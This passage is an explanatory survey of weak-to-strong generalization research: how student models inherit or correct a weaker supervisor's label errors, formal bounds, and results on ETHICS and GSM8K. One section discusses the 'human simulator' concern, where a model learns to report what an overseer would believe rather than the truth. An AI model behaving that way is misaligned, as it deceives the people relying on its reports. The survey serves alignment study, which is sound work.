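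They also had GPT-4 judge which of two questions was easier, and turned many of these comparisons into Elo scores. The scores agreed fairly well with human difficulty levels on MATH, a dataset of mathematics problems, but less well on some language tasks, where GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder. Strong models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of items generalised very well. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that noisy ratings could explain part of this success, since some of the "easy" training items may have been hard.

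A weak supervisor would label the hard items too, and the effect of those labels depends on the kind of errors it makes. If it guesses on a two-answer task, about half of its labels on hard items will be right, so they add noise but don't teach the student a wrong rule. If something about the hard items misleads the supervisor, such as a tempting but irrelevant detail, it may be wrong more than half the time, which gives the student a wrong rule to learn. The easy-to-hard experiments don't cover this second case.

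Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test datasets are too convenient, which is a reason for caution about the good results. They built datasets in which some other feature was more prominent than truth, the training set was unbalanced, or some questions had no well-defined answer. No easy-to-hard or label-free method they tested performed reliably well on any of these challenges, and combining methods only partly helped. The 2023 language tasks had roughly balanced classes, so they avoided at least the problem of imbalance.

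### When supervisor and student make similar mistakes

Artificial errors show that predictability can matter, but they don't identify which real supervisors will teach a student well. Goel and colleagues looked for a measure that would predict this before training. They compared each weak supervisor with its untrained student using CAPA, their probability-based version of error consistency. The formula is the same, but "observed" is now the chance that the models would agree if each picked an answer at random according to its own probabilities. If one model gives two options 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, this is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%. The measure averages this over all items. For questions with *n* options, the expected agreement is

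*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*n* − 1)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer.

Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students gained more accuracy when they were less similar to their supervisors (correlation −0.85). Some of this relationship arises because a supervisor that is far more accurate than the student has more to teach it. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35. Similarity alone explains about 72% of the variation in gains, but only about 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained.

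"Gain" here means the student's improvement over its own accuracy before training. On average, students were 75.1% accurate before training and 82.5% after, and their supervisors were 79.2% accurate. More than half of the average gain therefore brought the student level with its supervisor. A student that starts well below its supervisor and ends level with it has a large gain but a PGR of zero.

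The study also trained its students with the confidence loss, which could change how much similarity matters, so the correlation may not hold for naive training. Goel and colleagues also say they haven't shown that similarity causes smaller gains. Testing this would require making a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that.

Still, a plausible explanation is that training on weak labels reinforces mistakes both models already make, while the student may keep the right answer when only the supervisor is wrong, because its own knowledge conflicts with the label. When the models differ, the supervisor may also be right where the student was wrong. The correlation doesn't separate these effects, so it is only indirect evidence about copying.

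Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. If supervisors and students also came to make more similar mistakes, students might gain less from weak labels. But these comparisons were between models of similar ability, so they don't show that this is happening to weak-to-strong pairs.

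In a mathematical example from Li and Cai with two hypothetical cases, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The results differ because the student inherits the largest part of the supervisors' error if it can represent it, and filters it out otherwise. A supervisor with large errors that the student would filter out may therefore be a better teacher than a more accurate one whose errors the student would learn. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, similarly argue that students can correct a supervisor's errors when fitting them would mean making additional ones.

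### Would a student learn to predict its human supervisors?

The most serious version of this concern is that a capable model might learn to report what a person would say instead of what is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls such a model a "human simulator".

They illustrate it with an AI that controls a vault containing a diamond. The AI can predict what the vault's camera will show after a complicated series of actions. People want to train it to report whether the diamond is still there, but they can label only the situations they understand. Training might produce a "direct translator", which turns the AI's own understanding of events into an answer, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator will report that the diamond is gone,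 while the human simulator will report that it is still there.

If every training label is correct, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers during training, so they have the same training loss. If people make even one mistake in the labels, the human simulator fits them better because it repeats the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside because they thought that people could find ways to reduce them and that the problem was already hard with perfect labels.

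Friedl and colleagues prove formal versions of both parts of this argument. When the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, any model that is optimal for the training objective must give the evaluator's answer instead of its own best estimate where the two differ. This follows almost directly from the objective, which rewards agreement with the evaluator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make them elsewhere, a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally successful models may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

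Their example is a model that learns to judge computer code from a human engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are correct, the model could learn either to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict. The two would give different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

These theorems apply to models that perform optimally, so they don't show how likely ordinary fine-tuning is to produce a human simulator. A real student learns from limited data and usually stops well short of fitting the labels perfectly, and one solution may be much easier for it to learn than another. In the first weak-to-strong experiments, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors, which is some evidence that greater capability does not automatically lead to more copying.

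But the finding may not carry over to human supervisors. The students in those experiments may have found it easier to use what they knew about the task than to learn a small model's errors from scratch. A model trained on human writing may need only a few labels to recognise what a person would say, and larger models would probably be better at this. With human supervisors, copying could therefore increase with the student's size, and training could more closely resemble the experiment that put the weak label in the prompt.

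Some human errors would be unpredictable, either because they are slips or because they differ from one labeller to the next. These errors would tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but misconceptions that most labellers share would not. Christiano and colleagues recommend using data from different people who might make different mistakes, together with a small amount of very carefully checked data. Using different people would help only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

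There is little direct evidence from human labels. Burns and colleagues proposed using schoolchildren aged about eight or nine to supervise the strongest models, but did not try it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a small experiment on a task that pretrained models do much better than people. Five annotators labelled 48 training examples with 53.8% accuracy and scored 60% on a sample of the test set. Correct labels brought the model to 80%, but the annotators' labels did not bring out its full ability.

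This shows that poor human labels can hold back a stronger model, but not that the model copied the annotators' mistakes. Labels that are right only 54% of the time may carry too little information about the task. The experiment also put the labels in the model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them. A direct test would fine-tune a model on many human labels and check whether it agrees with the wrong labels more often than a ceiling model does.

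## Why would a student ever correct its supervisor?

Naive training rewards the student for matching every weak label, right or wrong. With unlimited labels and training time, a student that could represent the supervisor exactly should therefore end up reproducing it, including its errors.

Real students usually do better, so at least one of these conditions must fail. The student might be unable to reproduce the errors without making other mistakes, training might end before the student learns them, or the student might have too few labels to infer them. Researchers have proved results about each of these limits, mostly for models far simpler than language models.

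### Inputs the student treats as alike

Suppose a student judges 100 short scenarios that differ only in details it ignores, such as names and places. The action is acceptable in all of them, but the supervisor labels 30 as unacceptable. If the student gives the same answer to all 100, "acceptable" disagrees with 30 labels and "unacceptable" disagrees with 70. Training therefore favours the right answer, and the student corrects all 30 errors without any information about which labels are wrong.

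To copy only the 30 errors, the student would have to distinguish those scenarios from the other 70. If the errors are random, it can't do this for new scenarios. But suppose the 30 mislabelled scenarios all mention money and the other 70 don't. The student can then match every label by following the majority label in each group. It will also misjudge new scenarios that mention money.

The majority is less reliable in small groups. If each label independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, most labels will be wrong in 16% of groups of five, but in only 5% of groups of 15. A student that divides the scenarios very finely will therefore repeat more random errors. Dividing them too coarsely also causes errors. If 20 of the 100 actions really were unacceptable, a student that couldn't tell them apart from the rest would get those 20 wrong, even if the supervisor had labelled them correctly.

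Students can differ greatly in which inputs they treat as alike. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can match this rule perfectly by relying on those two words alone, so it can copy every error.

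Lang and colleagues trained a different student, a linear classifier on representations from SentenceBERT. SentenceBERT is a pretrained model that gives similar representations to texts with similar meanings. The classifier could not match the rule exactly. The table shows its worst results over five training runs, on reviews that the rule had labelled.

| True class | Rule's error rate | Student's disagreement with the rule | Student's error rate |
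|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 11% | 12% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 33% | 29% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the errors on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. Because there are only two possible answers, the figures also allow an estimate of copying:

agreement on errors = (student error − disagreement + supervisor error) / (2 × supervisor error)

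This gives about 14% for negative reviews and 59% for positive ones. Both are rough estimates, since the highest error rate and the highest disagreement may come from different runs.

### When similar inputs have different labels

Lang and colleagues also prove a formal version of the majority argument. Their theorem needs four assumptions:

- **Mostly correct labels.** Within each true class, the supervisor mislabels fewer than half of the inputs.
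- **Expansion.** Every input has a neighbourhood of similar inputs, such as its paraphrases. Take any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled inputs that the student gets right and treats consistently. If the set contains a share *s* of the correctly labelled inputs, its neighbours must include more than *c·s* of the mislabelled ones.
- **Robustness.** The student gives most inputs the same answer as their neighbours.
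- **A reasonable fit.** The student doesn't disagree with the weak labels too often.

Write *α* for the supervisor's error rate within a class. For a student that is consistent across all neighbours, the theorem gives

student error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + *α*(1 − 3*c*/2)

An inconsistent student has a weaker guarantee, with an extra term that grows with the share of inputs it treats inconsistently. A more general version of the theorem requires the student to agree with most, rather than all, of an input's neighbours.

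Suppose *α* is 30% and *c* is 0.8. The last term is then −6 percentage points, so a student that disagrees with 30% of the labels has an error rate of at most 24%. A student that matched every label would need an error rate of −6% or lower, which is impossible, so no student that satisfies the assumptions can copy this supervisor perfectly. The guarantee is quite loose, however. A student that disagreed with exactly the wrong labels would make no errors, but the theorem's upper bound would still be 24%.

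The last term is negative only if *c* is above two-thirds. For the film reviews, Lang and colleagues estimated *c* at 0.85 for the negative class and 0.50 for the positive class. A tighter version of the theorem gave upper bounds of 5% and 37% on the student's error, close to the actual 4% and 35%. The theory therefore distinguished the class where the student improved from the one where it didn't, though only for one dataset and one kind of student.

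Using the theorem to predict copying in advance would be harder. Measuring *c* requires correct labels, because researchers have to know which weak labels are wrong. Finding its exact value also requires an impractically large search. Lang and colleagues therefore checked only sets produced by repeated training runs, and could have missed a worse set.

They prove a related result for inputs that the supervisor leaves unlabelled. It requires large sets of unlabelled inputs to have enough neighbours among both the correctly labelled inputs and the incorrectly labelled ones. On reviews that the rule didn't label, the student's worst error rates were 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, much better than guessing.

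In the example of scenarios that mention money, most paraphrases of a mislabelled scenario would also mention money, so they would be mislabelled too. Mislabelled scenarios would therefore have few correctly labelled neighbours, *c* would be close to zero, and the theorem would not guarantee any correction.

### The misfit bound

In 2024, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved a simpler result, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, for tasks with numerical outputs. They measure every error as an average squared difference. The "misfit" is the average squared difference between the trained student's outputs and the weak labels. Under their conditions,

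student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. These are squared errors, so 0.30 doesn't mean the supervisor gets 30% of items wrong.

The bound requires all of the following:

- **Squared loss.** The student minimises the average squared difference from the weak labels.
- **A convex student class.** If the student can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them. This is true when researchers train only a final linear layer on fixed representations.
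- **A realisable target.** The correct function is one of those the student can learn.
- **An exact best fit.** The student finds the closest possible function to the supervisor's over all inputs, not just over a limited sample.

In the proof, each function is a point, and the error between two functions is the squared distance between them. The student ends up at the point in its class closest to the supervisor, and the correct function is also in that class. Because the class is convex, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the correct function meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the two squared distances from the student therefore add up to no more than the squared distance between the supervisor and the correct function. If the class is linear, the angle is exactly 90 degrees, and the student in the example has an error of exactly 0.18.

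The bound guarantees a gain only from errors the student can't fit, so a student that can reproduce the supervisor perfectly has a misfit of zero and no guaranteed improvement. Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit in experiments on synthetic data and on predicting molecular properties. The synthetic experiments mostly used linear final layers, so they tested the bound where its assumptions were most likely to hold.

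The guarantee can fail badly without convexity. Suppose the correct output is 0, the supervisor outputs 2, and the student can output only 0 or 3. The student will output 3 because it is closer to 2. The supervisor's squared error is 4 and the misfit is 1, so under the bound the student's error would be at most 3, but it is 9. When researchers fine-tune all the layers of a neural network, the functions it can learn generally do not form a convex class.

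Realisability matters because a student may fail to fit something true. Li and Cai give an example with three independent features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. Its supervisor's output is 2*u* + *z* + *v*, so the student learns 2*u* + *z* and the misfit is 1. Whether this helps depends on the correct function:

| Correct function | Supervisor error | Student error |
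|---|---|---|
| *u*/2 + *v* | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −*u*/2 − *v* | 11.25 | 8.25 |

In the top row, the supervisor was right about *v* and the student lost that knowledge. In the bottom row, the supervisor was wrong about *v* and the student removed the error. The inputs, the weak labels and the student's outputs are the same in both cases, so no amount of unlabelled data could reveal which one applies. For students of this kind, Li and Cai prove an exact formula:

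gain = supervisor error that the student filters out − error the student would make with correct labels

Charikar and colleagues also give a version of their bound that allows for limited data and for targets the student can only approximate. This version adds error terms that shrink as the student's best possible approximation improves and the number of labels grows. Other researchers have extended the result beyond squared loss, including to a reversed form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Even with these extensions, the result doesn't directly cover the accuracy of a fully fine-tuned language model.

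High misfit alone is therefore not evidence that a student has improved, because a badly trained student that gives arbitrary answers will also disagree with its supervisor. If the misfit is larger than the supervisor's error, at least one assumption must have failed, because the student's error can't be negative.

### Correction early in training, copying later

A student that can represent all of its supervisor's errors may still outperform the supervisor if it learns the task faster than the errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses this process for two small image-processing networks.

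Each artificial image contains noise and signals that indicate its class, some easy to learn and some hard. The supervisor is a linear network that can't learn the hard signals, because they appear with both positive and negative signs within the same class and their effects cancel out. The student is a nonlinear network that can learn both kinds.

In the simulations, 40% of images had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had one of each. The supervisor did well on images with an easy signal and guessed on the rest, so it was about 85% accurate. It used the easy signal to correctly label images that had both kinds, and the student could learn the hard signal from those images. Only about a quarter of all images with a hard signal had wrong labels.

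Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, there is a point early in training at which the student very probably gives the correct answer for every training image, including those with wrong labels. It also makes almost no errors on new images. In the simulations, the result depended on the number of weak labels:

| Weak labels | What happened |
|---|---|
| 75 | The student fitted every label, but its test accuracy stayed close to the supervisor's |
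| 2,000 | Test accuracy rose above the supervisor's |
| 20,000 | Test accuracy became nearly perfect early on, then fell as training continued |

Oh and colleagues observed the late decline but have not proved it. They suggest that once the student has fitted the correct labels, those labels have little further effect on its weights. The wrong labels still produce large errors, so they dominate the remaining updates and the student begins to lose the hard signals it had learned. This resembles the overfitting that Burns and colleagues observed in language models.

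Evidence from more realistic data is weaker. Oh and colleagues combined pairs of handwritten digits, darkened some of them and added noise. On average, students were 1.4 percentage points less accurate than their supervisors with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. This fits the theory, but the standard deviation of student accuracy across the five runs was 1 to 4 points.

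If the supervisor mislabeled every image that had only hard signals instead of guessing, half of the images with a hard signal would have wrong labels, and the student would no longer have a correct majority to learn from.

### Which errors the student filters out

*What Makes a Strong Model?* uses linear regression to study the same competition between the task and the errors. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the student's representation into directions, which are combinations of features. The student learns faster in directions where the data vary more, so at any point in training it has learned some directions and hardly begun to learn others.

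The student inherits the supervisor's errors in full in the directions it has learned. In the others, it inherits at most the supervisor's error multiplied by a factor proportional to *δ*², where *δ* is a number below one-half that depends on the cutoff between learned and unlearned directions. If *δ* is 0.1, a supervisor error of 0.20 in the unlearned directions contributes at most 0.008 to the student's error. With more training, the student learns more of the task but also inherits the supervisor's errors in each newly learned direction.

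Wu and colleagues separately analyse the case where the correct answer depends partly on a feature that the student can represent but the supervisor can't. The supervisor's labels lack that part of the answer, so even a student with unlimited data will learn to leave it out and will have a higher error than if it had trained on correct labels.

Their most optimistic result assumes that there are no such blind spots and that the task involves only a small number of directions. Under these conditions, the student beats its supervisor if it has enough weak labels, and with the best stopping point its PGR approaches 1 as the supervisor's own training set grows. The errors the student removes come from the supervisor's limited and noisy training, so this result doesn't cover a supervisor with a lasting misconception.

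Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate how large the gain can be in a similar setting. Their models are networks with a fixed random first layer and a trainable output layer. The supervisor has limited width, while the student is infinitely wide. After training for time *t*, the student has learned a fraction

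1 − e^(−*ψt*)

of each component of the supervisor's function, where *ψ* is the speed at which it learns that component. Suppose the task has a speed of 1 and the supervisor's error a speed of 0.01. At time 5, the student has learned 99.3% of the task but only 4.9% of the error. By time 500 it has learned 99.3% of the error too. If training continues indefinitely, the student simply reproduces its supervisor.

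On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the student's error cannot fall below the square of the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, for example, the student's is at least 0.01. For targets with a single level of complexity, stopping training at a well-chosen time reaches this limit up to a constant factor.

The gain can be smaller for more complicated targets. By the time the student has learned a slow component of the task, it may already have copied errors in a faster one. If part of the task is beyond the supervisor's capacity, stopping training early can't recover it. The results also depend on an unproved assumption that a simpler mathematical model accurately describes these random networks, although simulations closely match the calculations.

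Limiting the number of labels can have a similar effect to stopping early. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study linear models in which the student has the same capacity as its supervisor and trains until it fits the weak labels exactly. The student can still improve on its supervisor because a limited number of labels doesn't fully determine the supervisor's function. With too few labels, the student learns too little of the task, and with too many, it inherits the supervisor's noise. The range of label counts that works depends on the data and the noise, and can consist of two separate intervals.

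When the student is larger than its supervisor, either the number of labels or the student's width can limit its performance. If labels are the limit, adding more eventually removes the gain. If width is the limit, more labels help, but the student must be wide enough to improve at all. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, which found that additional labels eventually made students overfit to their teachers, even when the difference in capacity was large.

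### Would a strong enough student learn the errors anyway?

*Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these limits should eventually stop holding. It treats learning as Bayesian updating, where a learner starts with several hypotheses and shifts its belief towards those that best predict the data. If a strong student has a hypothesis that matches the supervisor exactly, enough weak labels should make it favour that hypothesis over the truth.

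A hypothetical calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the student can perfectly predict a particular supervisor's outputs, but initially considers it a million times more likely that the labels are correct answers with 30% random errors. The supervisor hypothesis gives every label a probability of 100%, while the random-error hypothesis gives each correct label 70% and each wrong one 30%. On average, each label multiplies the odds in favour of the supervisor hypothesis by about 1.8, so the two become equally likely after about 23 labels. If the initial odds against the supervisor hypothesis were 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to one, this would take about 3,800 labels.

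Real students may need far more labels, or may not have the right hypothesis at all. In the post's analogy, weak labels are like a textbook full of typos. A student that considers only grammatical sentences can't predict the typos and learns roughly what it would have learned from a corrected copy. A student stronger than its supervisor may also be unable to imitate it, just as a computer usually needs to be much more powerful than an old games console to emulate it faithfully. But according to the post, a sufficiently strong student with enough labels should end up imitating its supervisor. This might happen sooner if the student had seen many of the supervisor's outputs during pretraining.

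The post proposes to solve this by treating weak labels as "virtual evidence", which changes the odds less than a label known to be correct would. It also proposes limiting the labels' total influence, because weakening every label by the same amount would only delay imitation. For example, if each label counted 90% as much as the one before, their combined influence could never exceed that of ten full labels. In the million-to-one example, the student would then never come to favour the supervisor hypothesis.

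This proposal modifies naive training, and the post acknowledges that it hasn't worked out the formal details. The post also doesn't claim that the proposal would help students surpass human performance or cope with new kinds of data. The limit would apply to everything in the labels, so a limit low enough to prevent imitation might also prevent the student from learning an unfamiliar task.

### What the theories predict for predictable errors

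Suppose again that the supervisor is wrong about every scenario that mentions money and right about the rest, and that the student can easily recognise the pattern. The theories generally predict that the student will copy these errors, but they differ on whether stopping training early would prevent it.

| Theory | Prediction | Would stopping early help? |
|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | No guarantee of correction, because similar scenarios share the wrong label | Only if the student still treats scenarios with and without money alike |
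| Charikar and colleagues | No guaranteed gain, because the student can fit the errors | The bound doesn't cover it |
| Oh and colleagues | Correction only if correctly labelled scenarios teach a rule that also applies to those about money | Yes, if the student learns that rule first |
| Wu and colleagues | Full inheritance of the errors once the student has learned the relevant directions | Only if it learns them more slowly than the task |
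| Oliveira and Paquette | Eventual reproduction of the supervisor | Only if the errors are in slower components than the task |
| The LessWrong post | Eventual imitation, sooner if the student finds the pattern plausible from the start | It delays imitation by limiting the evidence |

Several of these predictions extend the theories beyond the settings in which researchers proved them. They do suggest that copying depends on how simple the error pattern is, as well as on whether one exists. If the student can detect the pattern at once, it may learn the errors as quickly as the task, leaving no good moment to stop training. If the pattern is complicated, the student may do well for some time before it starts copying the errors. In the artificial-error experiments, students overfitted fastest when the wrong labels were on the longest prompts, which is consistent with this.

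The film-review example also suggests how larger students in the 2023 experiments could have repeated fewer errors. The student with richer representations could copy the rule less well than the simple word-counting student, which could copy it perfectly. This is compatible with the Bayesian argument, which concerns what happens when there are enough labels and the student is strong enough.

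## What happens when moral judgement and arithmetic get the same naive training?

In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) used the same naive training on four datasets, including the commonsense morality part of ETHICS and GSM8K's arithmetic problems. On ETHICS, the student did worse than its supervisor in all four model pairs. On GSM8K, it did slightly better in three pairs and worse in one. But every model solved so few of the arithmetic problems that these small differences are weak evidence about either task.

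### The two datasets

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced ETHICS in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) to test how well language models predict widely shared moral judgements. In the commonsense morality part, the model reads a short scenario or a long story and judges whether the narrator did something wrong.

Crowdworkers wrote the short scenarios, often in pairs with similar wording but different verdicts. A made-up pair would be "I gave my neighbour's dog a biscuit" and "I gave my neighbour's dog rat poison". Other workers then relabelled the scenarios, and the researchers kept only those on which four out of five agreed.

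The long stories come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For example, a man might explain over several paragraphs that he announced his engagement during his sister's wedding speeches, and ask whether she is right to be angry. Each story's label is the verdict of the forum's readers, and the researchers kept only stories with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

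This filtering removes contested cases but not opinions that most voters share. Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, suggest that Reddit users may be especially quick to condemn people. In one of their examples, someone asks their sister to reply to their mother's messages after a family fight. The dataset's label puts that person in the wrong, but GPT-4 disagreed, and its explanation seems reasonable.

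GSM8K has more objective labels. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, hired people to write about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Every problem has a worked solution in ordinary language that ends in a number. A problem of this kind might be:

*A school buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 3 pencils to each of 14 pupils. How many pencils are left?*

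The solution would be that the school bought 4 × 12 = 48 pencils and gave away 14 × 3 = 42, so 6 are left.

Other workers solved each problem again, and the researchers fixed or discarded any problem on which the answers differed. In a second check on a smaller sample, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems. Disagreement about an arithmetic problem usually means someone made a mistake or the problem is ambiguous, whereas two people can disagree about a moral question even when both have read it correctly.

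### How Guo and Yang trained the models

Guo and Yang used four open models from 2023 and 2024, all since surpassed: Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Llama 2 7B supervised each of the other three, and Mistral 7B also supervised Llama 3 8B. The models are close in size, so most of the students are "strong" because of better pretraining.

Half of the original 13,910 ETHICS training examples (6,955) went to the supervisor, and the other half went to the student and the ceiling model. The GSM8K training set was also split in half, which left roughly 3,750 problems for each stage. The other two datasets were HellaSwag, where the model chooses a sensible ending for a passage, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Naive training was the baseline for testing ways of filtering and reweighting doubtful labels.

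All the models wrote their answers as text. For the short ETHICS scenarios, the question was whether a normal American would find the narrator's actions acceptable. For the long stories, it was whether a typical American would think the narrator did the right or wrong thing. Both prompts also included a request for a brief explanation after the verdict.

The wording comes from Rodionov and colleagues, who had found that small changes to it could greatly affect accuracy. GPT-4 was 95% accurate on short scenarios when they asked whether the action was acceptable, but only 78% accurate when they asked whether the narrator did the right thing. These figures come from samples of about 50 examples, and fine-tuned models may be less sensitive to wording. Rodionov and colleagues asked for the explanation before the verdict, and Guo and Yang reversed this order.

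Guo and Yang used the same order for arithmetic, with the number on the first line and the explanation on the second, so the model had to answer before writing any steps. This probably partly explains the low GSM8K scores. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give final answers without working, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Guo and Yang's ceiling models, which were trained on correct labels, solved only 7.4% to 12.6% of the problems.

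Text labels also don't show how uncertain the supervisor was, whereas the soft labels in the 2023 language experiments did. The paper doesn't specify whether the student also learned to reproduce the supervisor's explanations.

Guo and Yang trained every model for three epochs with LoRA, using the same settings for all four datasets. They don't mention early stopping. ETHICS has an ordinary test set and a harder one, and they don't say which one they used, so it is risky to compare their ETHICS scores with those from other studies.

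### Results for every dataset and pair

The table gives accuracy in percent, the student's lead over its supervisor in percentage points, and the PGR that Guo and Yang reported, rounded to two decimal places.

| Dataset | Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Naive student | Ceiling | Lead | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 13B | 79.0 | 67.2 | 84.2 | −11.8 | −2.25 |
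| ETHICS | Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | 79.0 | 73.4 | 89.8 | −5.6 | −0.52 |
| ETHICS | Llama 2 7B → Llama 3 8B | 79.0 | 60.5 | 86.5 | −18.5 | −2.44 |
| ETHICS | Mistral 7B → Llama 3 8B | 89.4 | 66.9 | 86.5 | −22.5 | Not valid |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 13B | 5.8 | 6.2 | 7.4 | +0.4 | 0.24 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | 5.8 | 5.9 | 12.6 | +0.1 | 0.01 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B → Llama 3 8B | 5.8 | 7.1 | 12.6 | +1.3 | 0.19 |
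| GSM8K | Mistral 7B → Llama 3 8B | 11.6 | 9.2 | 12.6 | −2.4 | −2.43 |
| HellaSwag | Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 13B | 80.1 | 81.2 | 85.5 | +1.1 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | 80.1 | 84.2 | 90.2 | +4.1 | 0.40 |
| HellaSwag | Llama 2 7B → Llama 3 8B | 80.1 | 78.6 | 89.1 | −1.5 | −0.17 |
| HellaSwag | Mistral 7B → Llama 3 8B | 89.4 | 86.6 | 89.1 | −2.8 | Not valid |
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 13B | 40.4 | 44.4 | 50.9 | +4.0 | 0.39 |
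| MMLU | Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | 40.4 | 50.9 | 59.4 | +10.5 | 0.55 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B → Llama 3 8B | 40.4 | 44.8 | 60.9 | +4.4 | 0.22 |
| MMLU | Mistral 7B → Llama 3 8B | 57.9 | 58.8 | 60.9 | +0.9 | 0.31 |

The naive student scored below its supervisor in seven of the 16 cases:

- **ETHICS:** all four pairs.
- **HellaSwag:** Llama 3 8B with either supervisor.
- **GSM8K:** Llama 3 8B with Mistral 7B as supervisor.
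- **MMLU:** none.

The ETHICS losses are too large to be explained by the choice of test items. The smallest loss is 5.6 percentage points, and even with only 1,000 test items, the standard error of the difference between two such models would be about 2 points. But four losses out of four are weaker evidence here than they would be from four separate experiments, because three of the students had the same supervisor. The paper also gives only one result for each case, without repeated training runs.

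The student model also seems to matter. Llama 3 8B had the two largest losses on ETHICS, and it was the student in every case outside ETHICS where a student did worse than its supervisor. Its accuracy on ETHICS was 60.5% with labels from Llama 2 7B and 66.9% with labels from Mistral 7B, the better supervisor. But Mistral 7B was itself 89.4% accurate, so the student fell further behind it than behind Llama 2 7B.

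Copying alone cannot explain why a student does worse than its supervisor, because a perfect copy would get the same score. With Mistral 7B as supervisor, the Llama 3 student got 33.1% of ETHICS items wrong, while the supervisor got 10.6% wrong. Even if the student repeated all of the supervisor's errors, it also got another 22.5% of items wrong that the supervisor had got right, so at least two-thirds of the student's errors were new.

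On GSM8K, the three gains are very small. With about 1,000 test problems, a gain of 0.1 points is one or two problems, and even the largest gain is fewer than 20. The loss of 2.4 points could also be due to chance, since its standard error would be about 1.4 points if the two models' results were independent.

Guo and Yang report accuracy and PGR but not how often students repeat their supervisors' errors. On both tasks, their figures are compatible with students copying none of those errors or nearly all of them. They also don't report how well the students did before training, so we can't tell how much of the loss on ETHICS was due to forgetting.

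### PGR exaggerates losses when the gap is small

The same loss can look small on one task and large on another, because PGR is very sensitive when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling score 80, 77 and 83 on one task and 40, 37 and 70 on another. Both students are three points worse than their supervisors, but the first has a PGR of −1.0 and the second −0.1.

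Guo and Yang's results contain a more extreme case. Llama 3 8B had a PGR of −2.44 on ETHICS with Llama 2 7B as supervisor, and −2.43 on GSM8K with Mistral 7B as supervisor, but it lost 18.5 points on ETHICS and only 2.4 on GSM8K. The GSM8K PGR is so low because the supervisor and ceiling are only one point apart. If the ceiling model had solved 13.6% of problems instead of 12.6%, the PGR would have been about −1.2.

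A one-point gap is also no larger than the difference between two copies of the same model. Mistral 7B solved 11.6% of the GSM8K problems as a supervisor, trained on one half of the training data, and 12.6% as a ceiling model, trained on the other half.

PGR can have the wrong sign when the supervisor scores above the ceiling. For Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ETHICS, the formula gives (66.9 − 89.4) / (86.5 − 89.4), or about +7.8, although this student had the largest loss in the table. Guo and Yang therefore treat PGR as invalid in such cases.

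Percentage points are a safer measure, but they can also mislead when scores are close to zero. On GSM8K, Llama 2 7B solved only 5.8% of problems, so its students could not have lost more than 5.8 points. The point losses alone therefore don't show that arithmetic protects students from bad labels.

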